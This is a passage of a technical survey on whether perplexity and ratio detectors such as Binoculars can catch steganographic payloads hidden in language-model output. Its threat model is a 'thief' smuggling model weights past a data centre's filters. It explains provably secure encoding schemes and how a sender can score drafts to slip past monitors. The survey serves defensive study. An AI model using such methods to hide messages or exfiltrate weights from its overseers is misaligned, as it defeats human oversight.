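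For A B A C, scoring with R and weighting with P gives a ratio of 1.60. If P both scores the text and supplies the weights, as the general formula implies, the numerator drops to 1.67 bits and the ratio to 1.38. The version Hans and colleagues ran is also easier to interpret, because text sampled from the observer at a temperature of 1 would average a ratio of about 1. The general formula has no such baseline unless the two models are identical.

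Smaller details can also change the result. Zhou and Zhan's code averages the denominator over every position, including one that has no next token to score. This hardly affects the ratio for a long page but could shift it for a one-sentence post. They also used a published threshold of 0.854 for the Falcon models, which is stricter than the original paper's 0.901, and chose not to apply it to any other pair of models.

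The two models must share a tokenizer, so researchers usually take both from the same family. An observer with a copy of the suspect model could therefore use it as P only if it had the same tokenizer as R.

### How well the detectors now separate human from machine text

All three detectors performed well in their original papers. DetectGPT raised AUROC by more than 0.1 on machine-written news articles. Fast-DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.99 when each of five models scored its own output, and 0.93 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which other models had to score. Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000.

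Those figures are now mostly of historical interest, and there were already warning signs at the time. When Hans and colleagues tested models available in March 2024, Binoculars missed 4 of 129 responses from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro but 75 of 129 from GPT-4. It had caught about 90% of GPT-4 responses in an earlier batch from the same collection of prompts. A change of model version may explain the drop, but Hans and colleagues don't establish the cause.

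In tests of several scoring pairs on several datasets, AUROC never fell below 0.996, but the share of machine texts caught, with one false alarm allowed per 10,000 human texts, ranged from 0.3% to 100%. AUROC measures the overall ranking, so it can be nearly perfect even when a few very machine-like human texts make a strict threshold useless.

In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) tested Binoculars on a harder collection, for which they showed eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, examples of human writing to imitate. Binoculars still had an average AUROC of 0.93 across six kinds of text. It scored 0.51 on a stricter measure, which also has a maximum of 1 but counts only thresholds where a detector catches at least half the machine texts and flags no more than 5% of the human ones. On this measure, Binoculars did better than every other detector on student essays but scored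 zero on tweets and product reviews, where no threshold met both conditions.

*SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the choice of scoring models. It tests both detectors with three pairs of models on two public benchmarks, EvoBench and RAID. The table below averages the results from the two benchmarks. "Caught" is the share of machine texts detected when 5% of human texts are wrongly flagged. The last two columns show results for the plain average log-probability.

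| Scoring models | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC | Caught | Binoculars AUROC | Caught | Log-probability AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.84 | 44.7% | 0.86 | 59.9% | 0.74 | 18.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 58.9% | 0.88 | 63.5% | 0.75 | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 27.5% | 0.73 | 35.3% | 0.80 | 28.7% |

An older scoring model can work better than a newer one. Switching from Qwen3 to LLaMA-3.1 more than doubles the share that Fast-DetectGPT catches and nearly doubles the share that Binoculars catches. With Qwen3, the simple average has a higher AUROC than either more elaborate method. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's training as a reasoning model may have altered the patterns these detectors rely on, but they don't test this.

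Text length also matters. When Jiang and colleagues cut creative writing samples to 75 tokens and scored them with Qwen3, both detectors had an AUROC of 0.79. Their own detector, SPADE, reached 0.98. It is trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing, which gives it an advantage on this task but would not teach it to recognise a payload.

Zhou and Zhan's disaster posts were even harder to classify. Humans wrote half of the 12,000 texts, some with light proofreading by a model, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to write realistic posts generated the other half. Across five pairs of scoring models, AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.52 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.42 to 0.49 for Binoculars, so neither did noticeably better than guessing. The Qwen pair did worst with both detectors, even though a Qwen model had written the machine posts. Scoring with a model closely related to the one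 that wrote the text doesn't guarantee a better result.

The detectors still failed with better thresholds. With the published Falcon threshold, Binoculars flagged 1.8% of machine posts and 1.4% of human ones. After Zhou and Zhan set a new threshold on posts about other disasters, aiming for at most 5% false alarms, it flagged 3.2% of machine posts and 2.5% of human ones. This test was unusually difficult because the posts were very short and some machine posts were identical to proofread human ones, so the results show how badly the detectors can fail rather than how they perform on ordinary prose.

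### When the target is a hidden message

Both kinds of text in a payload test are machine-generated, but a payload that raises surprisal still moves the text towards the human side of these detectors. In the earlier example "The results were", with R in both roles, the average surprisal of clean text is about 1.2 times what R's own text would have, and that of stegotext is about 1.3 times. Both values exceed the Binoculars threshold of 0.901, so the detector would lean towards classifying both texts as human. An observer who treated "human" as a sign of a payload would correctly flag the stegotext but would also flag the clean text by mistake.

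A false positive also means something different in a payload test. Hans and colleagues report a rate of one in 10,000, counting human texts that Binoculars called machine-written. In a payload test, a false positive is a clean machine text that scores too high. If an observer kept the Binoculars threshold and flagged everything above it, the false positives would be the clean machine texts that the original detector missed. In the March 2024 responses, the observer would flag 3% of Gemini's ordinary answers and 58% of GPT-4's. In the disaster posts, with the Falcon threshold, the observer would flag about 98% of the machine posts. Because these rates vary so widely, the rate for a new suspect model is unknown until someone scores its clean text.

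Many things other than a payload can make generated text score as human-like. Thorat and Caines describe an earlier benchmark in which paraphrasing raised the perplexity of machine text and made it resemble human writing. Zhou and Zhan had a model add a short emotional phrase to machine posts without changing the facts. With models from Google's Gemma family, this lowered the average Fast-DetectGPT score from −3.45 to −3.93. Original human posts averaged −3.79, so the added phrase moved the average by more than the gap between machine and human posts. A user who asks for a more emotional answer could cause a similar shift with no hidden message.

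A suspect model without instruction training could also cause a false alarm. If it resembles the observer model and samples at a temperature of 1, its clean text should have a Binoculars ratio of about 1, which is also about the average for human text with the Falcon models.

High accuracy at telling human from machine text is no evidence that a detector can find payloads. Suppose human texts have a ratio of around 1.00, clean machine texts around 0.80 and stegotexts around 0.81, each varying by a few hundredths. The detector would separate human from machine text almost perfectly but be nearly useless for finding the payload. If instead human and clean machine texts both had ratios very close to 0.95 and stegotexts were close to 1.00, the detector would fail at its original task but could still find the payload. Neither the excellent results on ChatGPT essays nor the poor results on disaster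 posts therefore show whether a payload test would work.

Dividing by an expected value can also hide part of the signal. An odd token makes the following words harder to predict, so the denominator rises and cancels some of the extra surprisal. Hans and colleagues scored completely random sequences of tokens, the crudest kind of payload, and found an average ratio of only about 1.35. The raw surprisal of such sequences is very high, but the ratio stays modest, presumably because the models' predictions become very spread out after a few nonsensical tokens. Binoculars classified these sequences as human with high confidence, as its design implies. An observer should therefore check plain mean surprisal as well as the ratio, and look for scores that are too high rather than too low.

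Hans and colleagues say they tested ordinary machine text and can't guarantee results against someone trying to fool the detector. A person hiding a payload may well be trying to fool it, and can run the same public models, score each draft and send only the ones whose scores look normal.

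## Which hidden messages must change the likelihood of the text, and which need not?

A sender who scores drafts with public models and discards the suspicious ones is protected only against tests that use those models. Information theory gives results that hold for every possible test. Some payloads leave the probabilities of the text unchanged, so no score can reveal them. Others are so large that every reference model must assign the text a lower probability.

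### Cachin's criterion

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the observer's task as a choice between two explanations of a text. Either it came from the clean distribution Q or it came from the stegotext distribution S, where both now cover whole texts rather than single tokens. Cachin measures security by the KL divergence between them:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, S) = \sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{S(x)}$$

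A scheme is ε-secure if this divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, which happens only when Q and S are identical.

The observer can make two mistakes. One is to flag a clean text, with probability α (the false-positive rate), and the other is to miss a stegotext, with probability β. Every test satisfies

$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, S)$$

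The left side is the divergence between the test's verdicts on clean text and on stegotext. It can't exceed the right side because processing a text never increases the divergence. A likelihood test turns a text into a score and the score into a yes or no, and each step can lose information about where the text came from but can't add any. This limit holds for any reference model and any scoring formula.

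In the earlier example "The results were", the code had a divergence of about 0.066 bits per choice. Suppose a test flags 5% of clean texts. If each text contains one such choice, the test can catch at most 14% of stegotexts. With ten independent choices the limit is 48%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. These limits apply even to the best possible test, in which an observer knows both Q and S and compares the two probabilities directly. An observer who has only R will usually do worse.

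Cachin also shows that, over many independent repetitions, the lowest achievable miss rate falls exponentially, and the divergence determines how fast. A distortion too small to detect in a short note may therefore be easy to detect in a month of server traffic.

### Payloads that leave the distribution unchanged

The code in the example is detectable because "good" and "strong" together have 65% of the probability, but the payload leads the sender to use one of them only half the time. The sender could instead let "good" stand for 0 and the other three words stand for 1, so that each group has exactly 50%. The sender would then write "good" for every 0 and, for every 1, draw among "mixed", "strong" and "poor" in their usual proportions.

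| Next word | Clean text | 65/35 grouping | 50/50 grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| mixed | 25% | 36% | 25% |
| strong | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| poor | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Payload | none | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mean surprisal under R | 1.87 bits | 2.00 bits | 1.87 bits |

Both codes carry one bit. The first raises the mean surprisal by 0.13 bits and the second doesn't change it. R's own text would average 1.53 bits, so clean text and text from the second code both have an excess of 0.34 bits, which comes from the difference between the models.

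The second code is a simple example of a coupling. Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, define a coupling as a joint distribution of two quantities in which each has its required distribution. Here the quantities are the payload and the text. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that a scheme is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if and only if it comes from a coupling. They also proved that the most efficient of these schemes are those whose coupling has the lowest possible joint entropy.

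The example shows why. If the sender ignored the payload and drew the word at random, the two would be independent, their joint entropy would be 1 + 1.74 = 2.74 bits, and the receiver would learn nothing. Under the 50/50 grouping, the word determines the payload, so the joint entropy is only 1.74 bits, and the 1-bit difference is the information the receiver gets.

Real probabilities rarely divide so neatly. Suppose that "Paris" has a probability of 98% after "The capital of France is". A coupling that always writes "Paris" for a 0 must also write it 96% of the time for a 1, so a receiver who sees "Paris" learns almost nothing. The iterative method that Sokota and colleagues describe therefore spreads the payload over many tokens. It keeps a running probability for each possible message (or part of a message), couples those probabilities with the next-token distribution, and updates them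 after every token. Finding the exact minimum-entropy coupling is too slow for large problems, so the method uses approximations. A poor approximation reduces the payload that fits in the text but doesn't make the message easier to detect, because every step is still a coupling.

Two constructions from 2026 use a secret key to make the coupling. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion language model, which fills in the blanks of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its basic step would work with any model that samples in the usual way. The key generates a random number between 0 and 1, and the payload shifts it. For a one-bit payload, a 0 leaves the number unchanged and a 1 adds one half, wrapping round at 1.

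When the probabilities of the four words are laid end to end, "good" occupies 0 to 0.50, "mixed" 0.50 to 0.75, "strong" 0.75 to 0.90 and "poor" 0.90 to 1. If the key gives 0.30, a 0 produces "good" and a 1 produces "strong". If the key gives 0.60, a 0 produces "mixed" and a 1 produces "good". The receiver knows the random number and can work out the bit. To everyone else, the number is uniformly random with or without the fixed shift, so each word appears as often as it normally would, and "good" is equally likely to mean either bit.

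*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) describes a method that hides far more data. It treats the whole payload as one number on a line, so a 16-bit payload is a number from 0 to 65,535. The method divides the line into one stretch per token, in proportion to the model's probabilities. The sender uses the key to generate a random shift, moves the number along the line by that amount, and writes the token whose stretch contains the new position. That stretch becomes the line for the next token, and the process repeats until only one payload fits. A receiver with the same model and key reverses the shifts. Because each shift makes every position equally likely, each token keeps its ordinary probability.

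A token with probability one half cuts the line in half and so conveys one bit, and a rarer token conveys more. The average payload per token equals the entropy. With GPT-2, the method carried 5.93 bits per token, 99.98% of the available entropy.

To see whether detectors could find these payloads, Yan and Murawaki generated 5,000 pairs of clean texts and stegotexts from each of three models. They trained classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models often used for sorting text, to tell them apart. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Perplexity showed no consistent shift either:

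| Model | Median perplexity, clean text | Median perplexity, stegotext |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.05 | 82.79 |
| OPT-1.3b | 74.09 | 72.66 |
| Llama-2-7b | 74.99 | 75.24 |

Qi and colleagues got similar results. Three neural detectors had average error rates between 49.0% and 50.7%, and the perplexity of stegotext matched that of clean text. Their payload was much smaller, at 84 bits per thousand tokens, because the method repeats each piece of the payload so that it survives editing.

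These experiments would be weak evidence on their own. A poor classifier also scores 50%, and the texts that Yan and Murawaki used for the perplexity comparison were short, since a 128-bit payload needs only about 22 GPT-2 tokens. The mathematical argument is stronger evidence. If S equals Q, any score computed from the text, including perplexity, log-rank or a Binoculars ratio, has the same distribution for both. Wang and Moulin state the general conclusion in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can reliably detect the message. An individual stegotext can still score high, but a threshold that flags 5% of clean texts will also flag 5% of stegotexts.

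Schemes that nearly preserve the distribution get most of this protection. With GPT-2, Yan and Murawaki measured an average divergence of 0.00016 bits per token for ADG, the grouping scheme from Zhang and colleagues. At that rate, one bit of divergence accumulates over about 6,000 tokens. Even at that length, a test with a 5% false-positive rate could detect at most about 60% of stegotexts.

### What the guarantee depends on

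The sender has to match the distribution of messages that the observer regards as normal. Cachin illustrates this with the one-time pad, a form of encryption that makes a message indistinguishable from random bits. If prisoners normally exchanged random bits, a one-time pad would be perfectly secure steganography, but no warden would let them exchange random bits. Even a mathematically perfect scheme can therefore be detected if its model of normal messages is inaccurate.

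Zhang and colleagues separate two sources of distortion in text from language models. The model's text differs from natural text, and encoding a message can change the model's text further. Distribution-preserving encoding removes only the second distortion. That is enough when the observer expects output from that model, but not when they expect a person's writing.

Whether a hidden message changes the likelihood of the text also depends on the sampling settings. Yan and Murawaki sampled from the full vocabulary at a temperature of 1, which leaves plenty of entropy for hiding data. If a server normally runs at a temperature of 0.5 and a thief raises it to 1 to fit more data, the thief preserves the wrong Q, and the mean surprisal rises. The prompt matters for the same reason. In Cachin's model, security can depend on what is normal given outside events that everyone knows about, such as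 the news or the weather.

Where a text ends is also part of its distribution, and Yan and Murawaki's method appears to have a weakness here. It stops as soon as the receiver can identify the payload. By their formula for the length of the line, when the payload is 128 bits long, the tokens before the last one must have a total surprisal below 128 bits. Clean texts with the same number of tokens would often exceed that. Yan and Murawaki dismiss the effect of stopping in their security proof, partly because they argue that an observer can't efficiently compute it without inside information. But an observer with the exact model and prompt could add up the surprisals and look for the pattern. The classifiers in their experiment were given only the words, so they were unlikely to find it. A sender could remove the pattern by continuing with ordinary sampling until the text reaches a natural end.

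The key must stay secret, because anyone who has it, the model and the prompt can decode the payload. An operator who knows which seed the server should have used can also replay the draw and compare the tokens. These methods use the key or the seed, so neither is a likelihood test of the text alone.

A short key can't supply unlimited true randomness, so both 2026 schemes stretch it with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random to anyone without the key. This makes their guarantee slightly weaker than Cachin's perfect security, because an observer with unlimited computing power could try every key. If the generator is sound, the guarantee covers every test that runs in a reasonable amount of time, including scoring a text with a reference model.

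The sender must also avoid reusing randomness. Suppose the key gives 0.30 every time a user asks the question that leads to "The results were". The next word would then always be "good" or "strong". Each answer would look normal on its own, and its likelihood score might not reveal the pattern, but an observer who counted the words in a hundred answers would notice that "mixed" and "poor" never appeared.

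### When a payload must raise the score

A hidden message that leaves the distribution of the text unchanged can't contain more bits than the entropy of clean text. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a scheme that approaches this limit for sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. A sender who wants to hide more has to change the distribution, and above a certain rate this will change the likelihood of the text under every reference model.

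If texts of $n$ tokens carry $b$ random payload bits per token, their average surprisal under the reference model R must be at least $b$ bits per token. There are $2^{nb}$ possible payloads, and each needs at least one text of its own so that a receiver with a fixed key and decoder can tell them apart. R's probabilities for all texts of that length add up to one. If R divided this probability equally among $2^{nb}$ texts, each would get $2^{-nb}$, which is a total surprisal of $nb$ bits, or $b$ bits per token. Dividing it unequally would make some texts less surprising, but would make others surprising enough to raise the average.

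The same result follows from cross-entropy, which is never below entropy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[-\log_2 R(x)\big] = \frac{H(S) + D_{\text{KL}}(S\,\|\,R)}{n} \;\ge\; \frac{H(S)}{n} \;\ge\; b$$

The last step holds because text from which someone can decode $nb$ random bits must have an entropy of at least $nb$ bits. This bound applies to the average over payloads, but fewer than one stegotext in 1,000 can have a total surprisal more than ten bits below $nb$.

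To use the bound $b$, the observer must compare it with $c$, the mean surprisal of clean text under R. The payload shift is at least $b - c$, so the payload must raise the score if $b$ is greater than $c$. Otherwise, whether the score changes depends on the encoding.

Suppose clean text averages 4 bits per token. A thief who treats a 200,000-token vocabulary as an alphabet for raw data hides about 17.6 bits in each token, so the mean surprisal must rise by at least 13.6 bits. A test would need only a few tokens to detect this. A code that hides one bit per token is three bits below the clean average, so the bound does not require the surprisal to rise. Such codes may still be detectable, as the 65/35 grouping was, but only because they distort the distribution unnecessarily.

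This also settles part of the earlier dispute about perplexity filters. A data centre that keeps the average surprisal of outgoing text at 4 bits per token limits any payload to 4 bits per token, whatever the encoding. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so a thief would need at least 2 trillion tokens to steal it, compared with about 450 billion using the raw-data code. The filter therefore makes the theft take more than four times as many tokens but doesn't prevent it.

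A difference between the models lets the sender hide slightly more information. In "The results were", Q has an entropy of 1.74 bits, while clean text has a mean surprisal of 1.87 bits under R. Any payload above 1.74 bits per choice must change the distribution, but the sender could reach about 1.80 bits without raising the mean surprisal under R by choosing word frequencies that fit R slightly better. An observer who knew Q could detect the change, but one who checked only mean surprisal under R would miss it. The less R resembles Q, the more extra payload the second observer can miss.

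The bound counts only the random bits in a payload, so an encrypted or well-compressed file counts at its full length. A file of a million zeros has almost no entropy and could be hidden in very predictable text. The bound applies only to plain surprisal, not to a ratio such as the Binoculars score.

The decoder must also be fixed before the sender chooses the payload. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Xiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that breaks this condition. The sender leaves an existing text untouched and trains a model that predicts missing words. The receiver reads a 0 where the original word is the model's top prediction and a 1 where it isn't. By training the model differently, the sender can make the same text yield any payload. No likelihood test of the text could find the message, because the message is in the model. The sender still has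 to get that model to the receiver, so an observer would do better to examine that transfer.

### Does keeping the meaning make a payload visible?

A 2026 theorem appears to contradict the results on distribution-preserving encoding. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, argues that hiding a payload in a text while keeping its meaning always makes the text more complex, however cleverly the encoder works. Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text. For an original text $M_1$, a payload $P$ and a stegotext $M_2$, the theorem states

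$$K(M_2) \ge K(M_1) + K(P) - O(\log n)$$

where $O(\log n)$ is an allowance that grows only with the logarithm of the texts' combined length $n$.

Shportko says that two texts have the same meaning if some description σ is enough to reconstruct either of them with only a fixed amount of extra information. Ignoring such small allowances, the proof runs as follows:

1. The receiver can extract the payload from the stegotext, so $M_2$ determines $P$.
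2. The stegotext determines the shared description σ, and σ determines the original text $M_1$.
3. $M_2$ therefore determines both $M_1$ and $P$. The encoder turns $M_1$ and $P$ into $M_2$, so the stegotext contains exactly the same information as the pair.
4. The payload is independent of the original text, so the complexity of the pair is the sum $K(M_1) + K(P)$.

The second step doesn't follow from the definition. Under the definition, σ determines the texts, but the proof requires that a text determine σ. Without that assumption, the definition excludes nothing. A file containing both a weather forecast and a sonnet is enough to reconstruct either one, so the two would count as having the same meaning.

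Adding the assumption creates a different problem. If two texts share a meaning, that meaning should be recoverable from either one. But then the original text determines σ, σ determines the stegotext, and the stegotext determines the payload, so anyone with the original text could work out the payload before the sender had hidden it. This gives $K(P \mid M_1) = O(1)$, while the fourth step requires $K(P \mid M_1) \ge K(P) - O(1)$. Both can hold only if the payload's complexity stays below a fixed constant, so the theorem applies to almost no payloads.

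The contradiction disappears if only the stegotext determines σ. But σ then contains the payload as well as whatever the two texts have in common, so it is no longer a description of shared meaning. It is still true that if someone can recover both the original text and an independent payload from a stegotext, the stegotext contains at least as much information as the two together. Ordinary rewriting doesn't meet this condition, because many different originals can lead to the same rewritten sentence. A sender could shorten a rambling paragraph, hide a few bits in the new wording and end up with a less complex text. Without the assumptions about meaning, the proof shows only that $K(M_2)$ is at least about $K(P)$, which is the counterpart of the surprisal bound.

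To get from complexity to perplexity, Shportko uses a language model's surprisal as a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. He assumes that the two are close for every text, but they can be far apart. A short program can print a million digits of pi, but a language model that can't calculate them will assign high surprisal to nearly every digit. The allowance of $\log n$ also matters for small payloads. In Shportko's experiment, encoded text did score higher on average than paraphrased versions, but the payloads were at most 18 bits, which may not be much larger than the allowance.

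Even a correct version of the theorem would not conflict with perfect security, because the theorem compares one text with its own original, while Cachin's criterion compares the distribution of stegotexts with that of clean texts. Suppose a sender adds 100-bit payloads to texts with a complexity of 900 bits, so that every stegotext reaches 1,000 bits. If clean texts are also typically around 1,000 bits, the stegotexts' complexity gives an observer who never sees the originals no reason to be suspicious. Equal complexity doesn't guarantee equal distributions, though, since a code can make some words too common without making the text more complex.

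When a model writes a new text, there is no original to compare it with. An answer with no hidden message might contain 1,000 bits of random choices. With distribution-preserving encoding, a hidden message could supply 100 of those bits in place of the random number generator, and the total would still be 1,000.

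## How much of a raised score comes from the difference between the two models?

An observer can compare a text's surprisal under the reference model with the surprisal expected for that model's own output. Averaged over many texts, the excess is exactly the sum of the model difference and the payload shift.

### Splitting the excess

The excess is the expected surprisal of the stegotext under R minus R's own entropy. Adding and subtracting the expected surprisal of clean text gives

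$$H(S,R) - H(R) = \underbrace{H(Q,R) - H(R)}_{\text{model difference}} + \underbrace{H(S,R) - H(Q,R)}_{\text{payload shift}}$$

Cross-entropy is entropy plus divergence, so the model difference is

$$H(Q,R) - H(R) = \big[H(Q) - H(R)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The term in brackets is positive if the suspect model is more random than the reference model and negative if it is more predictable. The divergence measures how much the two models disagree about which tokens are likely, and it is never negative. If the suspect model is predictable enough, its clean text can score below the reference model's own text even though the two models disagree.

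The payload shift depends on how the code changes the frequency of each token, weighted by how surprising R finds that token:

$$H(S,R) - H(Q,R) = \sum_x \big(S(x) - Q(x)\big)\big(-\log_2 R(x)\big)$$

The encoding's contribution to the score is zero if the encoding preserves the distribution, or if the effects of its changes to token probabilities happen to cancel out. The contribution is negative if the encoding moves probability towards tokens that the reference model R favours.

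The toy reference model again gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The suspect model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The sender hides one random bit in each token by writing A for a 0, and B or C in their usual 3:1 ratio for a 1. In the stegotext, the three tokens then have probabilities of 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125.

Mean surprisal is 0.884 bits per token for R's own text, 1.446 for clean text from the suspect model and 1.728 for the stegotext. The stegotext therefore scores 0.84 bits per token higher than R's own text. Of this excess, 0.56 bits come from the difference between the two models and 0.28 from the payload. The 0.56 bits consist of 0.41 from the suspect model's greater randomness and 0.15 from its disagreement with R.

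Two thirds of the excess therefore comes from the difference between the two models. The suspect model uses A 20 percentage points less often than R does, and the hidden message lowers that frequency by another 10 points. In both cases, the lost probability goes to B and C in a ratio of three to one, so each point adds the same amount of surprisal.

### The same score from different suspect models

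The two-thirds figure applies only to this example. The code makes A appear half the time, however often the suspect model would normally produce it. If the suspect models in the table below all divide the rest between B and C in the same ratio, the stegotext is identical for every one of them.

| Share of A in clean text | Model difference (bits) | Payload shift (bits) | Total excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
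| 92% | −0.34 | +1.18 | 0.84 |
| 80% (same as R) | 0 | +0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60% | +0.56 | +0.28 | 0.84 |
| 50% | +0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 40% | +1.12 | −0.28 | 0.84 |

The payload might explain all of the excess, none of it or more than all of it. Collecting more stegotext or using a better scoring method wouldn't help the observer decide which, because the texts have the same distribution in every row. The rows differ only in Q, which the observer doesn't know.

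In the 50% row, the code happens to preserve the suspect model's distribution, so all of the excess comes from the difference between the two models, even though every token carries a hidden bit. In the 40% row, the hidden message makes the text more likely under R than the suspect model's ordinary output is.

The 92% row shows why a low score doesn't rule out a hidden message. Suppose the sender hid a bit in only two of every seven tokens. The payload would raise the mean surprisal by 0.34 bits, exactly cancelling the model difference, so the stegotext would have the same mean surprisal as text generated by R.

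In real text, each word's probability depends on the preceding words, and a payload that changes one word also changes the context for everything after it. The split still holds if each term is calculated over whole texts and the observer divides by their length. Other scores, such as mean log-rank or the Binoculars ratio, also split into a part that would be present in clean text and a change due to the payload. The model difference reduces to the simple formula above only for surprisal.

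### A similar split with a different baseline

Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish two sources of distortion, but their baseline is natural text instead of a reference model. By their measure, a suspect model that imitated human writing perfectly would add no distortion of its own, yet it could still differ greatly from an imperfect reference model.

Their experiments show how the balance changes as encoding improves. On film reviews, arithmetic coding limited to the 300 likeliest tokens changed the model's probabilities about six times as much as ADG did, yet the text-level divergence from human writing was about 1.9 for both. With a crude code that divided the vocabulary into 32 fixed groups, the encoding distortion was about 2.5 bits per token and the text-level divergence was 73, so in that case most of the divergence clearly came from the encoding.

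Because the text-level figures compare embeddings, they support the general pattern but don't give a percentage for each cause.

### Model size and training data

A reference model tends to assign lower likelihoods to text from smaller models than to text from larger ones. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) used 23 models to score text that 15 models had written by continuing short human passages. The scoring models gave high likelihoods to text from models of their own size or larger, and lower likelihoods to text from smaller ones.

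Within the OPT family of models, OPT-125M consistently gave machine text a higher likelihood than human text. OPT-6.7B, which is more than fifty times as large, usually gave machine text a likelihood similar to or lower than that of human text.

Text from a smaller model probably scores higher for two reasons. The smaller model is less certain about the next token, so it writes more randomly, and it also makes choices that a larger model has learned to avoid. Using the largest available model as the reference could therefore be counterproductive, because clean text from a small suspect model would already score high.

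In practice, the reference model is more likely to be the smaller of the two. The LessWrong proposal, for example, uses a small trusted model to check the output of a large one. The size difference should then do little to raise the scores of clean text. This is less certain for current models, because most of the models in the experiment were early ones not trained as assistants.

Training data had a smaller effect. OPT-6.7B separated its own text from human writing with an AUROC of 0.91, and other OPT models scored 0.87 to 0.89 on that text. GPTNeo-125M, whose training data came from the same collection, scored 0.86, while a GPT-2 model of similar size with different training data scored 0.84. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the small gap to all these models having trained mostly on web data. But AUROC is only indirect evidence about surprisal, and a suspect model with specialist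 training could differ much more.

### Instruction tuning

Companies usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. This training makes its output much more predictable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effect with a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. The branching factor is the exponential of the mean entropy per token, so halving it removes one bit of entropy per token.

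Across several tasks, tuned Llama models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models, a drop of about 1.0 to 2.3 bits per token. The drop could be larger in the first few words, where in one case the factor fell from about 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to 0.3.

The consequences depend on which model does the scoring. If the reference model is tuned and the suspect is its base model, the entropy term alone adds 1.0 to 2.3 bits per token to the model difference. Any disagreement between the models adds more, so clean text would score very high. These figures are approximate because Yang and colleagues left out the least likely tokens when calculating entropy.

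If the suspect is tuned and the reference is the base model, the entropy term is negative by the same amount, and disagreement between the models pushes the score back up. The branching factor doesn't measure disagreement, so it can't show whether the total is negative, but an experiment by Yang and colleagues hints that it often is. When they gave a base model a short opening in the style of a tuned one, such as "Sure", the base model's output quickly became more predictable too. They take this to mean that the base model already contains the tuned model's predictable ways of writing. If so, the base model should assign low probability mainly to the opening words of a tuned model's answer.

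An observer who expected text to be about as surprising as the base model's own writing could then miss a large payload. The hidden message might raise an assistant's score by one bit per token and still leave it below the base model's usual score.

Instruction tuning also makes it harder to locate a payload within a text. *Nudging* (2024) compares base and tuned versions of models, including OLMo-7B, on mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended requests. The less certain a base model was about the next token, the more often its tuned version ranked a different one first. A payload can also carry the most data at uncertain positions, so tuning and a payload tend to raise the score in the same places.

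### Temperature and missing context

The effect of temperature also splits into randomness and disagreement. When a copy of the toy reference model R samples at a temperature of 1.5, its clean text scores 0.39 bits per token above R's own, with 0.32 bits from extra randomness and 0.07 from disagreement. At a temperature of 0.5, reduced randomness lowers the score by 0.64 bits and disagreement raises it by 0.17, so clean text scores 0.47 bits below R's own.

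Temperature should matter less if the suspect model is instruction-tuned. Yang and colleagues argue that such models are less sensitive to sampling settings because they have fewer plausible tokens to sample from. When one token has nearly all the probability, moderate changes in temperature rarely change which token is sampled.

They also varied how much information the prompt contained, such as by changing the number of worked examples before an exam question. In most tasks, this changed how predictable the answer was at the start and how quickly it became more predictable. Later in the answer, the branching factor was roughly the same regardless of how much information the prompt contained.

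This fits Gehrmann and colleagues' finding that the effect of a missing prompt fades. But the branching factor measures a model's uncertainty about its own continuation, whereas the reference model has to predict another model's. Yang and colleagues also found that inserting unexpected text partway through an output made the next words less predictable again. If a suspect model receives a search result halfway through its answer and the reference model doesn't, the gap between their predictions could widen again.

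### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, gives the cleanest measurements of model difference because the original model is available for comparison. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a simple method that takes the fine-tuned model's top token at each position and finds its rank in the base model's predictions. The position is "unshifted" if the token ranks first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

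*ADEPT* (2025) applies this method to models trained further on specialist text, and *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies it to models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Neither kind of training was related to hidden messages.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted | Minimum mean log-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full further training (*ADEPT*) | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
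| Full further training, mathematics (*ADEPT*) | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 0.13 |
| More selective training (*ADEPT*) | 88.8% | 9.0% | 2.2% | 0.09 |
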